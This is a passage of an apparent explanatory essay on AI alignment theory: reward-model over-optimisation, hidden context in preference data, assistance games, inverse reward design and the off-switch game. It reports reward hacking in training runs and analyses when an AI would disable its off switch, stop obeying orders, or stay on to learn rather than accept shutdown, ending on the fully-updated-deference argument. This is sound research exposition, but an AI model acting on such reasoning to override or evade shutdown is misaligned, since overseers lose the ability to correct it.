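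Newer training methods have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The model's reward for each answer was the share of a checklist that another language model, GPT-4o mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept climbing to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

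The stronger judge is also a language model, so its scores can also be wrong. Strictness alone would make its scores lower throughout, but wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. Yang and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's errors change as the answers change. They also found signs that the model had learned template-like shortcuts. Leaving out a random half of the checklist at each step reduced the fall on science questions, but only to 16.4 points.

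The reward here came from a fixed checklist and a judge, with no reward model fitted to comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied fitted reward models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

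In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The best true reward the researchers could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between 600 comparisons and 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted the results nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers have not yet tested whether growth is this slow with human judges, or when they train a chatbot instead of selecting among responses it has already written.

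Over-optimising a proxy can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that it depends on where the errors fall. In one of its examples, the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, so maximising the proxy minimises the true value. Something similar could happen on the shared drive, because records under a legal hold may look like obvious junk if nobody has opened them for years.

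The errors can be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the chatbot apologised persistently and the training run collapsed. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on the comparisons themselves, deteriorates in a similar way as the chatbot moves further from its starting point.

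### Comparisons that depend on something unseen

The comparisons so far have come from a single true reward function, but real comparisons usually depend on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who was judging or what that person knew. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these missing facts hidden context. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option.

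Suppose many office managers compare ways of handling old folders, of which 95% are junk and 5% contain files that a colleague needs. Each manager knows which kind of folder they are handling, but the data doesn't record this. The managers choose according to columns A and B and make no mistakes.

| Action | Average share of comparisons won | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 95% | 4.5 |
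| Compress | 52.5% | 5.95 |
| Leave alone | 2.5% | 0 |

The reward model ranks deleting first, although compressing is better on average. It would rank deleting first whenever more than two-thirds of the folders were junk, but deleting is the better policy only above about 96%. A comparison records that a manager preferred compressing to deleting, but not that deleting would have been 105 units worse. The Bradley-Terry model treats the 5% of managers who rejected deletion as having made a mistake.

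This can happen even when the majority is right. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one option is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. A second is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, and a third is always worth 2. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people choose the option with the higher expected utility. The reward model still ranks the second option above the first, because the second beats the third 90% of the time, which raises its overall win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for the first.

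A better fitting method can't fully solve this. Suppose an option is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Its average value is 1. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but people would still split evenly. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The reward model does rank options correctly if the hidden context adds random variation to each option's value independently and from the same distribution. That condition fails in the shared drive example, where the hidden fact changes the value of deleting by 110 units and the value of compressing by 1.

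Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which some labels marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these labels and used them to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

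When the researchers predicted a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the low end, the figure for the mixed labels fell to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But they had used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data, so that the prompt gave no indication of which standard applied. In the original data it often did, so hidden context probably did less damage there than in the experiment.

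### When one function is good enough

The single-function model can still be a good choice in some cases. Suppose the shared drive keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for a month, so that deleting something a colleague needs loses 5 units instead of 100. With a 95% probability on A, deleting is now worth 9.25 on average and asking is worth 8.75. An assistant that treats A as certain would delete, which is the best option here, and would avoid interrupting the principal.

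Mild optimisation also makes a single function safer. In the three-output example, choosing the best of four samples was a clear improvement even though the reward model gave the bad output the highest score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a KL penalty remained stable and kept models close to their starting point, while a method without that anchor caused severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The safe distance varied with model size, so developers can't simply reuse one setting. Marklund and colleagues similarly conclude, from theory, that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

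Developers can also collect new comparisons and refit the reward model as the chatbot changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next in a simulated benchmark. The results depended on how each round began, and some set-ups often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

A single inferred utility function is most reliable when the assistant's options resemble those people have already compared. High accuracy on test comparisons doesn't guarantee that the function will be reliable in use. *CriticHack* (2026) cites work showing that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to poor choices after optimisation, because optimisation changes which options come up.

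Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed representation of human values can keep an increasingly autonomous AI aligned, but grants that one is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring. An assistant that only clears temporary files would qualify if an administrator reviewed its log.

The method also remains common because it is convenient. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what they want, and reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer anyway. Cost matters too. Yang and colleagues could afford the stronger judge in their experiments only for periodic checks, because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Only those checks revealed the peak at step 240, since the training judge's score was still rising.

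## What does an AI gain by staying uncertain about the principal's goals?

In the shared drive example, the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that the files are junk (column A) and a 5% chance that someone needs them (column B). If it weighs both possibilities, it compresses the files instead of deleting them, which gains 1.45 units on average. Asking the principal first gains another 2.8 units.

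An assistant whose single utility function was the average of the two columns would also compress, so the assistant can get the 1.45 without staying uncertain. To get the 2.8, it has to use the principal's answer, which it can do only if it still treats the two columns as separate possibilities.

### A game with one hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard mathematical definition of an assistance game. It has seven parts:

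- a set of states S, such as "files intact" and "files deleted"
- a set of actions for the human, A_H
- a set of actions for the assistant, A_R
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible goals and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which goal θ is the true one
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and goal
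- a discount factor γ

A starting state and a goal are drawn at random from a prior that the human and the assistant both know. Only the human sees the goal. In each round, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

In the shared drive example, θ is either A or B, with prior probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the human can type a reply as one of their actions. Column C doesn't fit because the game assumes that the human knows θ, but the principal has never heard of the legal hold.

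The assistant's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and only its estimate of θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning and adopts their reward function as its own, so that it would want coffee for itself.

Because the reward is shared, the human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

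Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who thinks only about her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each yields a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

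Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. A principal who knows that the assistant is learning from her has a reason to act differently, to teach it what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared ordinary demonstrations with ones designed to teach, using a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Robots did better after the demonstrations designed to teach. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't establish how well real people teach.

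### Turning the game into a planning problem

When two cooperating players each have private information, their best strategies are generally extremely hard to compute, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem with one decision-maker who can't see part of the state, in this case θ. The proof also implies that the assistant can forget the history of the game as long as it remembers the current state and its probabilities for θ.

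The single decision-maker in this proof is an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. Nobody can program the human, so researchers usually start from a fixed human model, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action for each goal. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant again faces a POMDP. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit this version of the result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

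Let b(θ) be the assistant's current probability for each goal. When the human does something, the assistant updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The assistant chooses its own actions by looking ahead. For each one, it adds the average reward it expects now to the value of the beliefs it may hold afterwards:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ_θ b(θ) R(a; θ) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b_o) ]

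Here *o* is something the assistant might observe after action *a*, and b_o is its belief after observing it. (The formula leaves out the state *s* to save space.)

In the shared drive example, with no discounting, the formula gives asking a value of −1 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.75. The first term is the penalty for interrupting the principal, and the other two are the value of acting once the assistant is certain of A or of B. The principal is modeled as always answering correctly.

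### When no more evidence can arrive

Now suppose that the principal is on a plane and the assistant has to act without any further information about θ. Its probabilities b(θ) are fixed. For any plan π, the expected total reward is then

Σ_θ b(θ) · E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t; θ) ] = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R̄(s_t, a_t) ]

where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average reward function.

The left side calculates the plan's value under each goal and then averages those values. The right side averages the goals first and then evaluates the plan once. They are equal because the assistant sees nothing that depends on θ, so the plan leads to the same states and actions with the same probabilities whichever goal is true. The weights b(θ) can therefore move inside the sum. Since both calculations give every plan the same value, they also pick the same best plan.

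This proves Russell's point about averaging over candidate objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to a robot that has finished learning and works alone. If the human in the office-supplies example made two staples, and the robot knows she does this only when θ is below 1/3, the robot should act as if θ were 1/6.

For the shared drive, the averages are 4.5 for deleting, 5.95 for compressing and 0 for leaving the files alone. An assistant that stored only these three numbers, without the probabilities, would behave identically while the principal is on the plane.

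The two assistants behave differently when she lands. The one with three stored numbers would compress the files whatever she said, so asking is worth 5.95 − 1 = 4.95 to it, and it never asks. The engineer could add "ask: 8.75" to the list, but would need the separate columns to calculate that figure, and the assistant would need them to act on the reply.

The benefit of learning the true column before acting is the value of information:

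E[max_a U(a)] − max_a E[U(a)]

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action in each column, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75. The second is the result of the best single choice made without knowing the column, 5.95. The difference is 3.8, so the assistant should ask when the interruption would lower the result by less than that. The value of information is never negative, because someone who learns the column can always ignore it and make the same choice as before.

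However, the benefit of asking can be zero or too small to justify the interruption. If an interruption subtracts 1 from the payoff, asking is the best action when the probability of A is between 25% and about 99%. Below 25%, the assistant compresses without asking. The answer could still change its decision, but deleting junk gains only 4 more than compressing it. At 25%, the expected gain from asking is therefore 1, which only just offsets the interruption, and at lower probabilities the gain is smaller. Above about 99%, the assistant deletes without asking.

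### The off-switch game

Sometimes the principal can't answer an open question but can veto a plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering one action, whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to press the off switch.

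Acting at once is worth E[U], and being off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it continue when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if U could be either positive or negative.

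Suppose U is +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%.

| Robot's choice | U = +10 (60%) | U = −10 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. If the probability of +10 were 99%, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The robot would still prefer to wait, but only by 0.1, so even a small loss from the delay could lead it to act instead.

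The averaging argument doesn't apply here because the human's decision is evidence about U. If lightning pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of E[U], or 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who added terms to a robot's utility function to try to make it accept being switched off. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

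On the shared drive, the assistant could announce that it is about to delete the files and wait for approval. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, where the 1 is for the interruption. Acting at once is worth only 4.5. An open question is worth slightly more than waiting, at 8.75, because under B an answer would let the assistant compress the files, while a veto would leave them untouched.

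Designers can make a robot less useful by making it too uncertain about a person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which the robot gets a noisy signal about those preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. More uncertainty than that gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful. The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it had to work out which one to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot's uncertainty and its usefulness.

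The result assumes that the human knows U and never makes the wrong decision, and that the robot remains unsure about U. It also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide by itself.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A principal can also write down a reward function, which the single-function approach then treats as her goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as one more piece of evidence about what she wants. People write reward functions with particular situations in mind, so a reward function is good evidence about what they want in those situations but poor evidence about what they want in others.

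In their example, Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, and she writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot then comes across lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

To avoid this, the robot needs a model of how designers choose reward functions. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what she really wants:

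P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote down, w* is the list she really has in mind, and M̃ is the training environment. The features φ(ξ) count what the robot encounters on a route ξ, such as squares of grass, and E averages over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The model again assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, this time in choosing among reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over w* from w̃.

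If the training environment contains no lava, every route through it crosses zero squares of lava. The true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect which reward function Alice would write. After reading her reward function, the robot knows more about how she feels about grass, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

Uncertainty about the reward won't necessarily keep a robot out of lava if it plans using the average. Suppose a route through one square of lava saves 4 units of time, and the robot considers reward weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning with the average would discard the uncertainty the robot had computed.

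The robot therefore draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. With a weight of −10, the shortcut is worth −6, so the robot goes round. The uncertainty now changes the robot's behaviour even though the robot learns nothing more, but only because the robot no longer maximises expected utility.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They also did so in a harder version, where the robot had no built-in way to recognise lava and saw only 50 numerical readings for each square. All the methods did worse when the robot first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains, because it could then mistake lava for the target.

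In another test, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, even the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Its choices also depend on where zero reward is set. Adding the same amount to every option's reward under one set of weights doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average, but it can change which case is worst. The researchers therefore had to pick a reference point, and the robot's typical experience in training worked best. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that designers make random rather than systematic errors.

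The shared drive example illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of staying uncertain. When the principal typed "free up space", she was probably thinking of old drafts and installers. The request would have been equally sensible whether or not she cared about preserving evidence, so the assistant can't infer from it how to treat a folder of correspondence with the company's lawyers. An assistant that noticed this could continue to treat column C (the legal hold) as possible. If it planned for the worst of the three columns, it would leave the folder alone, since each of the other actions could lose at least 80.

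With only columns A and B, the same rule makes the assistant compress the files, because 5 is the best worst case. Asking has a worst case of 4, so the assistant would never ask, and it would get 5.95 on average instead of 8.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be a better use of the robot's uncertainty than avoidance alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) continued the work but still assumes that the designer's reward function leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training.

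### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger world in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can hold one of ten types of block (counting air), so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

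The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could build a house when it knew the blueprint, but as an assistant, the basic version contributed nothing and the best of many variants built about 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do very little.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The program then simulates possible futures with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. At each simulated step, it averages the reward over the possible houses. Unlike the assistant with three stored numbers, it recalculates the probabilities after each simulated human action, so the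 search can account for what the assistant would learn.

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when tested with the same simulated human as PPO, and the human needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Laidlaw and colleagues then switched to a more realistic simulated human, which combined imitation of real players with planning, and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on how developers train language models. One learned to predict a human builder's next action and acted when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

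| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed participants. In one example, it had built the walls a block too high. When the human removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

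The experiment doesn't establish that assistance games work better than RLHF. The imitating assistant learned its role from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, whereas AssistanceZero could practise against a simulated human for as long as the researchers liked. The experiment also had no full RLHF baseline. Developers usually apply RLHF to single responses, and people find it hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

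It also doesn't separate the benefit of uncertainty from the benefit of planning, though one other test is suggestive. Removing the part of the network that remembers earlier events reduced the assistant's share of the house from about 25% to roughly zero. Apparently, an assistant that can't accumulate evidence about the goal can't help much in this game.

Minecraft is a favourable setting in other ways. The researchers trained the assistant on a collection of real houses, so it began with a realistic idea of what people build, but nobody has comparable data on what office managers want. The game could also score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could apply the method to chatbots by having language models play the human and judge the results, but they haven't tried it.

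### How well can the two players learn to cooperate?

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible cooperation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such guarantees for a simpler game repeated T times. In each round, the human sees her current goal and acts. The assistant sees only her action, then responds, and both receive the same reward. Her goal can change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions.

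The principal and the assistant have to develop something like a shared code. Suppose the principal only ever types "tidy" or "clear", but on different days she wants the assistant to delete, compress or back up files. They have to settle which response goes with which word, and one of her three wishes won't have its own word. They also have to learn the code while using it, so an action that communicates well may bring less reward in the current round.

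To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward the players actually got)

The best pair is the one somebody would choose if they knew every goal in advance. The players aim to match it when α = 1, and a smaller α sets a lower target.

The human's algorithm works out a good pair of strategies from her goals so far and rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant time to learn what her actions mean. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each human action and adapts when the best response changes. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their total regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, although halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how the human will spell out new strategies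 through her actions, regret grows only with about the square root of T, and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

In the long run, then, the players get at least about 63% of the best possible reward. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP. Hardly anyone expects that to be true, because it would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

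The problem is hard because there are so many possible codes. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The researchers make the problem manageable by showing that it has diminishing returns. Each extra pairing of a word with a response helps less if the existing pairings already serve most of the principal's wishes. For problems of this kind, efficient algorithms can find a solution with at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best solution's value.

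The bound applies to the hardest games, so assistants in other games may lose less than 37% of the possible reward. In many real tasks, the principal and the assistant already share a language, and a few words can distinguish most of the goals that matter. But the hardness result shows that no fast method can guarantee near-perfect cooperation in general, so developers who want that guarantee will have to rely on special features of the task.

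The positive result is further from practice. It assumes that the human follows her half of the algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a chatbot usually can't. The running time also grows with the number of possible goals, which rules out anything on the scale of the Minecraft game. Agreeing on a code in advance has advantages, but it is also risky. Hadfield-Menell found in his dissertation that, in a related game, players who use their actions purely as signals can learn as well as possible, but can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the human encodes them.

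### Does a trained network reason this way?

All of this theory describes an assistant that assigns explicit probabilities to different goals and uses them to choose what to do. Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a good account of what people should want from an AI, but that they don't fit how developers currently build AI systems. In deep learning, developers use training to search for a network that performs well on the training examples, rather than writing the decision-making program themselves. Many different networks can perform well. Some may track what the principal might want and update on her behaviour, while others get the same results another way, and training doesn't determine which kind developers get.

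Suppose two assistants both learn to ask before they delete files. One asks because it is unsure whether anyone needs them. The other asks out of habit whenever the word "delete" appears. They behave identically in training, but if the principal tells them to "purge" a folder, only the first has a reason to ask. The off-switch theorem applies to the first assistant but gives no assurance about the second.

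Shah also points out that researchers lack good methods for handling explicit probabilities over very large sets of goals. AssistanceZero partly addresses this, since its network outputs probabilities for the block in each position that developers can inspect. But those probabilities may affect its final behaviour less than its design suggests. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, without using its predictions about the house, the assistant still built 27% of the house. The network may still have been weighing possible houses internally, or it may have learned habits that work equally well on houses like those in its training data, and its score would be the same either way.

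## When does uncertainty stop making an AI defer to its principal?

Even an assistant that assigns probabilities to different goals will sometimes act without deferring to its principal. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because it can learn from her decision whether its plan is good. It learns less if she makes mistakes, and nothing if it already knows what she wants.

### A principal who makes mistakes

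Suppose again that an action's value U is +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, where *p* is above one half. The human now makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever value U has. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

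Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to

e < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the probability that the robot makes a mistake by acting alone. The robot therefore defers only to a human who makes mistakes less often than it would.

| Human's error rate | p = 0.6: wait | p = 0.6: act | p = 0.9: wait | p = 0.9: act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
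| 0% | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |

With p = 0.6, the robot defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. With p = 0.9, the limit is 10%. A robot can therefore stop deferring to someone as it becomes better informed, even if that person's judgement hasn't changed.

The rule e < 1 − p holds only when the possible gain and loss are equal. On the shared drive, deleting junk gains 10, but deleting files that someone needs loses 100. If the assistant is 95% sure that the files are junk, deleting them at once is worth 4.5. Announcing the deletion and waiting for the principal, who gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, is worth 8.5 − 14.5e. Waiting is therefore better as long as the principal errs less than about 28% of the time, even though the assistant would be wrong only 5% of the time by itself. If the assistant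 can also compress the files, which is worth 5.95, the limit falls to about 18%.

The rule also assumes that she errs equally often whatever is at stake, but people are less likely to misjudge a large difference than a small one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this. The human first tells the robot which option she prefers in each of several pairs, such as two risotto recipes, and the robot uses her answers to estimate her utility function. The robot then proposes something new, and either goes ahead or lets her choose between the proposal and the status quo. Random noise distorts her judgement each time she compares two options.

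Let *m* be the robot's estimate of how much better its proposal is than the status quo, *s* the standard deviation of that estimate, and *n* the standard deviation of the noise in her comparison. Measured from the status quo, acting is worth *m*. After some rearranging, their formula for the value of waiting is

m · Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) · φ(m/t), where t = √(s² + n²)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If s = 0, the second term disappears and the first is smaller than *m*, so a robot that is certain its proposal is better never waits for a human who might err. If n = 0, the human makes no mistakes, and waiting is always at least as good as acting.

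Between these extremes, whether the robot should defer depends on m, n and s. Suppose m = 1 and n = 1. A robot with s = 1 should act, because waiting is worth 0.98 and acting is worth 1. A robot with s = 2 should wait, because waiting is now worth 1.32. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but it isn't sufficient. If communicating with the human reduces the value of the outcome, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it already knows the answer.

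Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only the most probable utility function, but sometimes did when it kept a probability distribution over utility functions. The three methods they used to calculate that distribution gave similar results. The simulations illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence about real people, because the simulated humans made exactly the kind of error that the robot expected.

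Deference can also decline as a robot learns from a person's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order in each round and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The human is Boltzmann-rational, so some of her orders are mistakes, and the robot treats them all as evidence about her reward function. A robot that always obeys can't do better than her orders. A robot that maximises expected reward under a correct model does at least as well on average, but it sometimes disobeys unless she is perfectly rational.

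In simulations, a robot that learned from a human's orders gained more reward than one that always obeyed. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when that was the best choice. Robots gained most from disobeying the least rational humans, but they took longer to learn when to do so because those humans' orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot can be quite obedient early on even if it uses a single best estimate of the reward. Their robot picks the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring any prior. It follows the first order if any robot that learns a reward in this setting would. This is consistent with the simulations in which a single estimate never led to deference, because here the robot has already received the order and fits its estimate to it. In the signalling game, the robot has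 to decide whether to wait for another decision, and a robot with no uncertainty expects to learn nothing from one.

### When the assistant has learned enough

On the shared drive, the assistant stops asking and deletes the files once the probability that they are junk (column A) rather than needed by someone (column B) passes about 99.05%, or odds of 104 to 1. If the assistant is 95% sure they are junk, the odds are 19 to 1. A single piece of evidence that is six times as likely if the files are junk as if someone needs them, such as a log showing no recent visits to the folder, would raise those odds to 114 to 1, which is past the threshold.

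If A and B are the only possibilities and the probabilities are right, this is what the principal would want, because the interruption costs more than the small remaining risk. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the same process is dangerous in a very capable AI. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out his argument. (Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment.)

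Let V be what people really value. The AI considers three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. The case for deference rests on two premises:

1. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three functions. Otherwise the AI could simply bring about that outcome.
2. The AI believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right. If U₂ is right, people left to themselves will pursue a goal V₂ that does fairly well by the standard of U₂, and likewise for the other two.

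Suppose the AI has started to act on U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. It could now optimise the average of the two, or it could shut down and let people pursue whichever goal is right. It prefers to shut down if

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where *c* is the best compromise the AI can find, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve under each goal. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the compromise scores 40 under either function and people would score 60. The AI shuts down, even if it could score 100 by optimising the right function, because it doesn't know which one that is.

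Two further premises reverse the result:

3. The AI can stay on, keep observing people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that function better than people could.
4. The AI can foresee this before it has learned anything.

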